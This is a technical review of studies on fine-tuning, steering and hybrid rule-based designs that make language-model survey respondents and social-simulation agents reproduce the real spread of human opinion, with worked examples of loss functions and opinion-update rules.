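If 60% of a group answers "yes" to a question, a model trained to predict each person's answer has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69 when it gives "yes" a probability of 50%, 0.67 at 60% and 1.85 at 99%. The loss is lowest at exactly 60%. It is high at 99% because a model that is almost sure of "yes" has a large loss for each person who said "no". Training on individual answers therefore teaches the model the group's split, although no single answer contains it.

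Researchers can still lose the spread of opinion when they collect a model's answers. If the model gives each of 100 personas a 60% chance of answering "yes", sampling from those probabilities will produce about 60 "yes" answers, while always taking the most probable answer will produce 100.

Researchers can also train a model on the full distribution of a group's answers by minimizing the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. For a given human distribution, this differs from the average cross-entropy on individual answers only by a constant, so the ideal model is the same. This method is more convenient because one example replaces hundreds of individual answers and researchers need only the totals for each group. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, note that some earlier work used only the most common answer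 as the target. A model that fit this target perfectly would always give that answer.

Preference training (DPO) can use pairs in which a person's own answer is preferred and someone else's different answer is rejected. In the example, "yes" is the preferred answer in 60% of the pairs. The ideal model does not end up at 60%, however. Its odds of "yes" are

new odds = old odds · (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

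where β again sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier probabilities. If the model starts at 50–50 and β is 1, it ends at 60–40. If β is 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

| Training target | Ideal probabilities | Random draws | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 100 / 0 |
| The group's distribution | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 100 / 0 |
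| The group's most common answer | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Preference pairs, β = 0.05 | 99.97 / 0.03 | almost 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Real training usually stops short of this, but preference pairs still push towards the majority answer even when the data contain a large minority.

### A few thousand answers can restore the spread

Skobelev, Fithian and Han tested training on individual answers in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026). They used four post-trained models with at most 4 billion parameters each and three surveys: 376 questions from the General Social Survey, 53 from the World Values Survey and 44 from the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a demographic group, for example by decade, age range, sex, race, region and education. The researchers read the model's exact probability for each option, so random sampling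 and temperature did not affect the results.

They repeated the training with different amounts of data, from about ten answers to 4.7 million. The table shows the median collision ratio as a range across the three surveys. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers match each other as often as people's do.

| Model | Before training | Highest during the experiment | With all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
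| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05–2.42 | 1.92–1.95 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28–2.92 | 2.19–2.72 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.18–1.97 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99–1.10 | 1.34–2.22 | 0.99–1.02 |

Before training, three of the models gave answers that were much too uniform. Qwen3.5 2B started with about the right amount of variety, and small amounts of training made it worse. With more than roughly 3,000 training answers, the median was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

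On the General Social Survey, 3,000 answers amount to only about eight per question, and the researchers tested 18,270 combinations of question and group. Most of these combinations can't have appeared in the 3,000 examples, so the models must have learned something general about how much people disagree.

Training also brought the models' answers closer to the human distribution, which the collision ratio doesn't measure. Before training, 32 to 76% of a model's answers would have had to change to match the human distribution for a typical question and group. This share was more than 30% even for Qwen3.5 2B, whose collision ratio was already nearly perfect. After training on all the data, the share fell to between 6 and 11%.

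Those human distributions included people whose answers the researchers had used for training. When they compared the models only with people left out of training, the median collision ratios were still between 1.01 and 1.08. But they did not leave out any questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to new questions, which a pollster would need to know.

### New questions, groups and countries

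Suh and colleagues tested this with 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. For each of 22 groups, such as people in the South, they trained four base models on the group's whole distribution of answers. They tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from other waves of the panel and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein-1 distance from the human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

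| Model | Pew, best prompt | Pew, trained | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Even split | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| Second human sample | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

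Training reduced the distance between the models' answers and the human answers by 32 to 40% on the Pew questions and by 34 to 42% on the other survey. The paper's summary gives a maximum of 46%, which is more than these figures support. The trained models were still about three times as far from the human answers as a second sample of people would be.

Training helped about as much for groups the model had not trained on. With Llama 2 7B, it closed an average of 47% of the gap between prompting and the second human sample for the 22 training groups, and 45% for four age groups, although the training data included no groups defined by age. The model also learned to tell groups apart. Its answers for one level of education differed more from the answers of people at another level when the two levels were further apart, as happens between real groups. The untrained model did not show this pattern.

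More data would help, but slowly. A quarter of the training data produced 72 to 78% of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral would need 25 times their data to reach a distance of 0.07.

#### How much the models learn about countries

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models in a similar way on World Values Survey results from 46 countries. They measured the match as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, so a perfect match scores 1.

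With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average score on new material rose from 0.61 to 0.82. It reached 0.88 to 0.89 on familiar questions in new countries, but only about 0.78 on new questions, even in familiar countries. Cao and colleagues conclude that new questions are harder than new countries. Their results for the four Llama and Vicuna models clearly support this, but the three Qwen models scored about the same on new and familiar questions in new countries.

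In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one, which should ruin any prediction that depends on the country. The trained Llama model still scored 0.79, so most of its improvement came from learning how people in general answer surveys, and only a little from learning how countries differ. The models' answers also varied less between countries than real answers do, both before and after training. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, training reduced this variation further. A model can therefore learn a realistic spread of opinion within each country while making the countries too similar.

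### Imitation and preference on the same data

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared training targets directly. Its dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 Americans in 210 experiments. In a typical experiment, people see different versions of a text, called conditions, and then answer the same questions.

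The researchers trained models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. Each persona described an individual participant's demographics. One version of the training taught the model to imitate the participant's answer, and another used preference pairs built from the answers of participants with different demographics. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 14B. "Individual score" is 100 minus the average error as a percentage of the scale, so higher is better.

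| | Individual score | Wasserstein-1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.9 | 0.205 |
| Trained on individual answers | 69.5 | 0.151 |
| Trained on preference pairs | 74.0 | 0.181 |
| Uniform guess | 61.2 | 0.203 |
| Resampled human answers | – | 0.125 |

Imitation best matched the distribution of answers, while training on preference pairs was better at predicting what individuals would say. Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern, with a distance of 0.153 after imitation and 0.185 after preference training. Both methods used the same data, so this is the strongest evidence that the choice of training target matters. It also fits the 60–40 example, in which preference training moves a model towards the majority answer and so makes it right about individuals more often.

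Kolluri and colleagues also tested Llama on conditions held out from experiments it had otherwise trained on. Imitation reduced its distance from the human answers from 0.219 to 0.077. When the training answers included written reasoning, the distance fell to 0.063, a 71% improvement and closer than the resampled human answers were. But the model had already seen other participants answer the same question, and experimental conditions often change answers only slightly, so it could do well by repeating what it had learned from the other conditions. When the researchers held out outcome questions instead, the improvement was 49%.

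### Why one study found the opposite

In another paper from September 2026, Ziaei trained models on the World Values Survey and found that the models' spread of opinion shrank slightly after imitation training and more after preference training. Lack of data can't be the reason, because Ziaei used 100,000 answers, and 3,000 were enough for Skobelev and colleagues. The studies differ in several other ways.

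| Study | Training target | How the researchers read answers | Persona | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skobelev and colleagues | Individual answers | Exact probabilities | Demographic group | Used in training |
| Suh and colleagues | Group distribution | Exact probabilities | Group with one shared trait | New |
| Cao and colleagues | Country distribution | Exact probabilities | Country | New and used in training |
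| Kolluri and colleagues | Individual answers or preference pairs | One answer per person | Individual | New experiments, conditions or outcomes |
| Ziaei | Individual answers, preference pairs or rewards | One answer per person, at a temperature of 0 | Individual, including values | New |

The training target explains part of the conflict. Ziaei's preference training used a β of 0.05, the value in the 60–40 example. The resulting models hardly changed their answers when Ziaei raised the temperature to 1, so the probabilities themselves had become concentrated. More data would not fix this, because the target differs from the human distribution. Skobelev and colleagues also distinguish errors caused by too little data from errors built into the training objective.

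The training target can't explain why imitation also narrowed the spread in Ziaei's study, since Skobelev and colleagues used imitation too. The most likely explanation is that the two studies read the model's answers differently. If a country had two personas, one split 60–40 and the other 55–45 in favor of "yes", a model with perfect probabilities for both would have a collision ratio of 1 in Skobelev's study. In Ziaei's, at a temperature of 0, it would have a spread ratio of 0, because both personas would always say "yes". The two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

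Ziaei rejects this explanation, but tried higher temperatures only on the models with preference training. Nobody has reported what happens when the imitation-trained model answers at random according to its probabilities. Cross-entropy trains a model to predict the whole distribution of answers for each persona, and the narrowing comes from taking a single answer from that distribution. Ziaei argues instead that cross-entropy trains the model to predict each persona's average answer, and that averages vary less than people do, but this is true of training that minimises squared error.

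In Ziaei's study, preference training matched the human distributions better than imitation did, with a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.73 against 0.89. This result directly contradicts Kolluri and colleagues, but reading answers at a temperature of 0 could also explain the difference. If the benefit of imitation lies in the probabilities of the less popular answers, that setting would hide it.

Individual personas are a weaker explanation, because Kolluri and colleagues also used them and imitation still improved their distributions. Ziaei's personas were more detailed, so people who share one disagree less, but the answers Ziaei needed to reproduce still varied a great deal within personas.

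Training on human answers probably still helps on new questions, though less, since Suh, Cao and Kolluri and their colleagues all found improvements on them. But they measured distance from the human answers, which can fall while the spread narrows, as happened in Ziaei's study. Ziaei also trained on only 15 questions, while the smallest training set that Suh and colleagues tried, a quarter of their full set, would still have covered far more.

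There is therefore good evidence that preference training concentrates answers, but the evidence that the temperature of 0 explains the rest is only suggestive. Researchers could settle much of the matter by reading the probabilities of Ziaei's imitation-trained model on the same six questions and comparing them with the untrained model's.

### Steering a model from the inside

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state* or *activations*, which the next layer transforms. *Steering* means adding another list of numbers, called a direction, to the hidden states to change the output without changing the model's weights.

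Researchers can find a direction for an identity by having the model answer questions as different people and comparing its hidden states. Suppose a state had only two numbers, and the averages were (2, 5) for retired people, (4, 5) for employed people and (6, 2) for students. The overall average is (4, 4), so the direction for "retired" is (2, 5) − (4, 4) = (−2, 1). Adding this direction to the model's hidden state should make any answer more like those it gives when it plays a retired person. The direction comes from the model's portrayal of retired people, so it may include the model's stereotypes of them.

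Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, used this method on simulated respondents. They first examined the hidden states of 500 agents and found that these spread out in the middle layers, then bunched together in the later ones. They think this bunching causes the uniform answers. But some bunching is expected, because in the last layers every agent is about to write one of a few numbers.

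Their method keeps the persona in the prompt and adds a direction for each of its attributes:

new state = old state + identity direction + random noise

The software adds the directions at every token of the prompt and answer. Early layers receive the directions for attributes such as living with one's parents, middle layers receive those for religion and immigration status, and later layers receive those for education and social class. The noise is meant to represent differences between people who share the same attributes.

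The method also includes "value vectors", which the researchers trained on text in English, Chinese, Arabic, Spanish and Russian. For each answer, the software picks one of these languages at random, translates the prompt into it and adds that language's vector, so an American persona may answer in Arabic. The vectors can add variety, but they don't represent the simulated person's values.

#### Results on the World Values Survey

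The researchers simulated 100 respondents answering 259 questions. The table compares identity injection with a plain prompt and with SimVBG, which gives each persona a backstory and had the best KL divergence of the seven alternatives. The "entropy gap" is the difference in how evenly the simulated and human answers are divided among the options. Lower is better for both measures.

| Model | KL, plain prompt | KL, SimVBG | KL, injection | Entropy gap, plain prompt | Entropy gap, injection |
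|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.40 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.29 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.02 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.08 |

Identity injection had the lowest KL divergence with all four models. The identity directions contributed most to the match. Removing them doubled the divergence for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.97, although this may have removed the noise too, since the method adds the two together. Removing only the noise gave a divergence of 0.72 and raised the entropy gap from 0.03 to 0.23, so much of the variety came from random noise.

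This kind of variety has the same weakness as variety from a high temperature. The software draws new noise for each token, so it doesn't give a persona a lasting opinion that differs from those of similar people. The entropy gap can't reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on who gave which answer.

The results are also less general than one might expect from a test of four models on 259 questions. The researchers drew the 100 respondents from an international survey of more than 97,000 people, so each country supplied only one or two on average. The comparison can show whether the simulated world population has enough variety, but not whether simulated Nigerians or Germans do. They also chose the layers by how closely the resulting answers matched human ones and set the amount of noise separately for each model, from 0.07 for Llama to 0.35 for Qwen2.5 14B, so a new survey might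 need different settings.

Wang and colleagues describe questions about personal beliefs as relatively difficult for their method, but in their results questions about political engagement were even harder. The KL divergence was between 0.75 and 1.25 for political engagement, compared with 0.38 to 0.68 for beliefs. The method will probably improve simulations of political opinion by less than its overall average.

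### What past surveys can't supply

A model trained on old surveys can still fail on a new issue. The test questions in these studies were new to the model but not to the public. Suh and colleagues trained on Pew surveys from waves 61 to 132 of the panel, and their test questions included a survey about guns from the earlier wave 26. This fairly tests whether a model can handle another topic, but not whether it can predict opinion on an issue that has only just arisen. No earlier survey shows which groups will object to a new technology or politician.

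Training also fixes opinions at the time of the survey. Skobelev and colleagues put the decade or year into their prompts, which lets a model learn how opinion changed in the past, but it has no answers from the future. Filling in a missing year is easier. Ziaei cites Kim and Lee (2023), who trained a model on the General Social Survey and estimated individual opinions well for years when a question was missing from the survey, but did worse on questions that had never been included. A better test for a pollster would be to train only on surveys before a certain date and then predict how opinion changed afterwards.

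A model trained on human answers can still miss the links between one person's answers. Suppose that 60% of a group support a carbon tax and 60% support a ban on petrol cars. If the same people support both, 60% of the group hold both views, but if the opinions are unrelated, only 36% do. The results for each question are identical in both cases, so a model can't learn the difference from group distributions. It can't learn it from individual answers either if each training example contains only a persona and one question. The model will then draw the two answers separately, and any link between them has to come from the persona.

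Researchers could include some of a person's other answers in each training example, so that the model learns how likely a supporter of the tax is to support the ban. They would need records of individuals, because published totals don't contain this information. Interviews are a richer source. Anthis and colleagues, in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), discuss interview-based simulations that predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. They caution that the right baseline for this result is unclear, because knowing the most common answers can be enough to score well above chance.

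## Keeping opinion change outside the language model

Accurate starting opinions are of little use if agents drop them once they start talking. Some researchers therefore have a program, rather than the language model, decide how opinions change. The program stores each agent's opinion as a number and updates that number with a fixed rule, usually a version of the classical equations. The language model only writes the agents' messages and rates how strongly each message supports or opposes the issue.

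### One update, step by step

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SCIOMIND*, designed a rule of this kind to prevent what they call over-smoothing, in which agents discussing a controversial topic converge too quickly on neutral or agreed positions:

next opinion = (1 − ρ) · [(1 − λ) · current opinion + λ · opinions heard] + ρ · anchor

Opinions run from −1 to +1, and λ sets how strongly others influence an agent's opinion. The *anchor* is an opinion calculated from the agent's memories, and ρ is its weight. Unlike a fixed starting opinion, the anchor can change as the agent gains experience.

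The formula takes the neighbours' stored numbers directly, but other systems rate the neighbours' messages instead. Suppose an agent's opinion and anchor are both −0.8, λ and ρ are both 0.2, and the agent hears one supporter with a stored opinion of +0.8. In a system that rates messages, the update would go like this:

1. The program puts the supporter's +0.8 into a prompt, and the language model writes a message.
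2. A language model or classifier rates the message. If the wording is as strong as the stored opinion, the rating is +0.8.
3. The rule gives 0.8 · (0.8 · −0.8 + 0.2 · 0.8) + 0.2 · −0.8 = −0.54.
4. The program stores −0.54 and uses it in the prompt for the agent's next message.

The language model can't change the stored number directly, but opinions can still collapse toward neutral if the messages are milder than the numbers behind them. Suppose two camps at +0.8 and −0.8 hear only their own side, and the agents have no anchor. The update rule alone would keep the camps apart, but if every message sounds half as strong as the stored opinion, each opinion shrinks by 10% per round. The camps reach ±0.28 after 10 rounds and ±0.10 after 20. An anchor at the starting opinion, with a weight of 0.2, would stop the decline at about ±0.57.

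If the model distorts one side's messages more than the other's, opinions converge toward the other side. For example, if everyone hears everyone and the model expresses support accurately but makes all opposition sound neutral, the same two camps end up agreeing at about +0.2. Gu, Luo and colleagues reported a similar problem in *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties* (2026). When they told Gemini to write as someone with an opinion of −1 on COVID-19 vaccines, it often produced neutral or even supportive posts, so they replaced the numbers in their prompts with real users' past tweets.

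The rule can also pull opinions toward the middle by accident. SCIOMIND gives distant opinions less weight, down to zero, but the formula in the paper doesn't rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. If an agent at +0.8 has half its neighbours at +0.8 and half at −0.8, it ignores the opposing half, but the "opinions heard" come to 0.4 because the ignored neighbours count as zeros. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix divides by the total weight and gives 0.8, so researchers should check the code as well as the formula.

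### Language-model leaders with rule-based followers

Running a language model for thousands of agents is expensive, and a small share of social media users write most of the posts. In *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*, Mou, Wei and Huang (2024) therefore used a language model only for influential and very active users. Their system, HiSim, used GPT-3.5 to simulate 300 of these core users and a rule to update the opinions of 700 ordinary users. Software turned each core user's post into a number that the rule could use. Ordinary users did not influence core users.

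The researchers simulated Twitter users during the #MeToo movement, the overturning of Roe v. Wade and the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. They tried five rules for the ordinary users. The table shows the correlation between simulated and real average opinion over time, first with the rule applied to all 1,000 users and then with the language model playing the core users.

| Rule | #MeToo | Roe v. Wade | Black Lives Matter |
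|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded confidence, one message at a time | 0.48 → 0.70 | −0.78 → 0.36 | −0.44 → 0.12 |
| Bounded confidence, several messages | 0.03 → 0.65 | −0.75 → −0.08 | −0.30 → −0.24 |
| Influence fades gradually with distance | −0.07 → 0.72 | 0.08 → 0.43 | 0.27 → 0.61 |
| Distant opinions repel | 0.20 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.66 | 0.45 → 0.52 |
| Lorenz model (several psychological effects) | −0.47 → 0.61 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.44 → 0.51 |

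Adding the language model improved the correlation in all 15 cases, most of all where the rule got the direction of change wrong. It also reduced the error in the standard deviation in 13 cases, although that error was below 0.02 even with the rules alone. The error in the average opinion grew in eight cases. Mou and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5's tendency to take clear stances in favour of the movement, and the core users had trouble writing anything unsupportive. Even if the rule for followers is neutral, their opinions will drift if their leaders all lean the same way.

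Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Social Opinions Prediction Utilizes Fusing Dynamics Equation with LLM-based Agents*, put the leaders under a rule too. A leader's new opinion was a weighted average of the rule's result and the language model's answer, which could only be −1, 0 or +1. There were nine followers for each leader. They moved towards opinions similar to their own, and in each hourly round they had a 90% chance of losing some interest in the story:

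opinion after decay = opinion · exp(−0.5 · |opinion|)

An opinion of 0.8 falls to 0.54 in one such step. The researchers added this decay because average opinion on the Chinese platform Weibo returned to about 0 after each of the four news stories they studied. In all four, later information turned the public against the first version of events.

The simulated averages correlated with the real ones at 0.88 to 0.97, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 for a language model alone. A purely rule-based model built from experiments with people reached 0.83 to 0.95 and had a higher correlation on one story.

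Yao and colleagues scored only the average opinion, which would be 0 both for a public that had lost interest and for two equal, opposing camps that were still angry. The decay rule moves every follower towards neutral, so it would be badly wrong about the camps.

*SocioVerse2* (2026) connects leaders and followers with "mirror agents". Each core user has a copy among the rule-based users, and the program overwrites the copy's opinion with a rating of the core user's latest message. The followers therefore react to what the model wrote, including any mildness it added.

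### Mixing the two kinds of agent

These results don't show how much of the loss of spread comes from the language model's updates. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, tested this by varying the share of language-model agents from none to all in nine steps. They ran 540 simulations of 50 agents, whose starting opinions came from Reddit comments about gun control and abortion.

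A rule-based agent averaged its neighbours' opinions with its own starting opinion, which had a weight of 23 to 41%. In every round, an agent played by the model Phi-4 read its own opening statement and its neighbours' texts, then wrote a new opinion, which a trained classifier scored from −1 to +1. After each round, every agent connected to the five others whose current opinions were closest to its own starting opinion.

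| Share of language-model agents | Standard deviation, gun control | Standard deviation, abortion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The starting opinions and the rule for choosing neighbours were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that replacing numerical updates with Phi-4 narrows the spread of opinion. It doesn't show that Phi-4's agents changed their minds more easily, because the classifier scored only their texts, and a firm opponent who wrote politely would also count as a moderate. The study had no human discussions to compare with, so the rule-based populations could be more divided than real people would be.

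*AgoraSim* (Chen, 2026) offers a general tool for such comparisons. The tool runs populations with a chosen ratio of language-model, random and classical agents, which all report their decisions in the same format. It then compares that run with a matched run of classical agents. Chen warns that people can read too much into simulations with language models, and presents the comparison as a way to find cases that need checking against real data.

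### Opinions that never change

The simplest way to keep a population divided is to leave out the update. Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, did this to study how people react to a polarised platform. They gave 30 agents fixed opinions on universal basic income, with peaks around −0.8 and +0.8 in one version and a single peak around 0 in the other. GPT-4o-mini wrote posts to match each opinion and rated the posts of others. A rule then set the chance that an agent would react:

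chance of reacting = base chance × factor for strong opinions × factor for agreement or disagreement

Agents were most likely to react to posts they agreed with, but strong disagreement could also lead them to comment or repost. After ten rounds, agents in the polarised version had written an average of 5.5 comments each, compared with 1.6 in the moderate version. Each of 122 human participants then used one version of the platform for ten minutes. Those on the polarised platform found the debate more emotional and less uncertain than those on the moderate one did, and found group identity more prominent.

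Two of these findings partly result from the prompts, which told agents with strong opinions to write with more emotion and certainty. But the study doesn't have to explain why the camps persist, because the division is a condition of the experiment and the researchers measured how real people responded.

### How well the anchor works

In SCIOMIND, an anchor makes agents resist changing their opinions but doesn't stop them from doing so. Its weight ranges from 0.05 to 0.5 depending on the agent's personality, and is higher for agents that are more conscientious or less open to new experiences. Agents with different starting opinions converged on neutral without the anchor, but with it the variance of their opinions was 0.35 (a standard deviation of about 0.6).

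Yang and colleagues also simulated the reaction to the overturning of Roe v. Wade, starting with equal numbers of supporters, opponents and neutral agents. The mean stayed at 0 and the bimodality coefficient was 0.56. They interpret this as a stable set of opinion clusters, though a flat distribution has the same coefficient. The agents' messages were much milder than real ones. In tone, 33% were negative and 40% were neutral, whereas in a sample of tweets 97% were negative and none were neutral. The researchers attribute this partly to the model provider's safety rules.

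The anchor worked less well in two other cases. When 43 agents discussed Australia's social media ban, the diversity of opinion fell from the equivalent of about five evenly used positions to about two and a half. In a simulation of the 2024 American election, 27 of 32 citizens supported the Democrats, although the Democrats lost the real election. The simulation's log also lists opinion changes that came from agents' own responses, including one that moved an agent's opinion by 2 points, the full width of the scale, in a single round. The language model was therefore still changing opinions, and an anchor can't hold an opinion in place if the model can bypass it.

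### Opinions and network ties that change together

People also change whom they follow, which can keep opposing camps apart. Gu and colleagues had language models update both opinions and follows, and used a set of equations as the baseline. They simulated about 1,000 active users in each of three real networks: Twitter users discussing COVID-19 vaccines, Twitter users discussing the war in Ukraine, and Bluesky users discussing the 2024 American election. In each of 2,000 steps, a random user read a few posts and wrote one expressing their updated opinion. With a set probability, the user then unfollowed one account and followed another.

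All five models reproduced the real networks' division into communities better than the equations did. Results on other features were mixed. On Bluesky, the equations better reproduced how strongly users with similar opinions clustered together.

For opinions, the table covers only users who changed their stance in reality, and gives the percentage whose new stance the simulation got right. Most people don't change their stance, so a simulation in which nobody changes would look accurate if all users were counted.

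| Method | Vaccines | Ukraine | American election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Equations | 34 | 41 | 40 |
| Language models (worst to best) | 34–40 | 39–46 | 37–45 |

The language models beat the equations in 10 of 15 comparisons, but no model was best on more than one topic, and even the best got most changes wrong. These results support using language models to simulate who follows whom more than using them to determine how opinions change.

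### Which design decisions matter most

*The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, May 2026) compared seven design decisions in 595 simulations of up to 4,096 agents. The agents had no external opinion scores, so the researchers surveyed them every 250 steps. They varied the language model, the number of agents, the type of network, whether similar agents started close together, whether agents saw their own survey answers, whether a biased news account was present, and how many agents each of 25 specially trained versions of the model played.

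The choice of language model had the largest effect on how much agreement changed, but it explained only 9% of the variation. The biased news account had no measurable effect. Some factors changed the effects of others. For example, agents played by Qwen lost less of their agreement when they could see their own survey answers, while those played by Minitaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, lost the same amount either way.

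The 25 versions came from training each model on posts by different clusters of social media users. Without this training, Qwen's agents began with complete agreement on two of the three survey questions and 91% agreement on the third, even though their prompts gave them different personalities. They also changed their answers less often, at a rate of 0.06 compared with 0.21 for the trained agents. The trained agents still began with 85% agreement on average.

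Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues say that training on social media text made disagreement possible. But they compared one model with 25 versions of it, so some of the variety may come from having many versions rather than from the text itself. They also had no human answers to the survey, and they caution that livelier opinion change isn't necessarily more realistic.

An external opinion score would solve part of Qwen's problem, because the program could assign varied starting opinions, but it wouldn't make the messages varied. Training on social media text might help with that, since it made the discussions slightly harder for a classifier to recognise as artificial. None of these studies tested the two remedies together.

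### Does a good match prove anything?

If a researcher chooses a rule under which opinions are slow to change, two camps will stay apart because of that choice. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, two equal camps in which everyone hears everyone else keep a share of their spread equal to their stubbornness. If the standard deviation among real people fell from 1 to 0.6, setting stubbornness to 0.6 would match it perfectly. The researcher could have matched any other value between 0 and 1 the same way, so the match is no evidence that the rule describes people.

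The best reply is to fit the rule on one period and test it on another. Suppose a later debate starts with camps at ±0.9. With stubbornness still at 0.6, the rule predicts a final standard deviation of 0.54. An actual value of 0.5 would support the rule, because the result could have contradicted it. If the camps instead move apart to ±1, the rule's prediction is less accurate than assuming no change.

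| Study | How the researchers set the rule | Human data for comparison | Separate test event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | Fitted it to a movement's first event or phase | Opinions during the second | Yes |
| Yao and colleagues | Searched for the highest correlation | Average opinion in four stories | None described |
| Yang and colleagues | Experts adjusted it until the patterns looked realistic | Topics and tone of tweets | No |
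| Jiang and colleagues | Chose a range of weights in advance | Starting opinions only | No |

Only HiSim passed a test of this kind, and its correlations in the table above come from the second events. Mou and colleagues fitted the rules without the language model, because hundreds of runs with it would have cost too much. The improvement from adding the model is more convincing because they had not adjusted the rules to suit it.

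But the test is weak evidence of whether a rule keeps the right amount of division. The core users' real posts were mostly supportive or neutral, so the populations did not contain two strong camps. The ordinary users' starting opinions also came from their tweets during the event that the researchers were trying to predict. If opinions changed little, those starting opinions alone would produce nearly the right spread, and the study had no baseline in which opinions stayed the same.

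The other studies have weaker defences. Yao and colleagues used the same settings for all four stories, which is better than adjusting them for each one, but they gave the simulation the correcting news at the time it really appeared, so the timing of the reversal was an input. Gu and colleagues compared their results with real networks, but the rewiring probability that matched best ranged from 0.03 on Bluesky to 0.5 for Ukraine, and a researcher simulating a new debate wouldn't know which value to use. Probine and colleagues tested fitted rules on unseen runs, but those were runs of language models, so the tests show only that the rules describe simulated agents.

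A convincing test would need a public with two real camps and repeated measurements of the same people. The researchers would fit the rule to the first months, hold it constant, and predict the whole distribution of opinion in the following months. They would compare this prediction with two others, one that assumes nobody changes their opinion and one that uses the same rule without a language model. If the language model's messages don't make the rule more accurate, the simulation is a classical opinion model with realistic dialogue.
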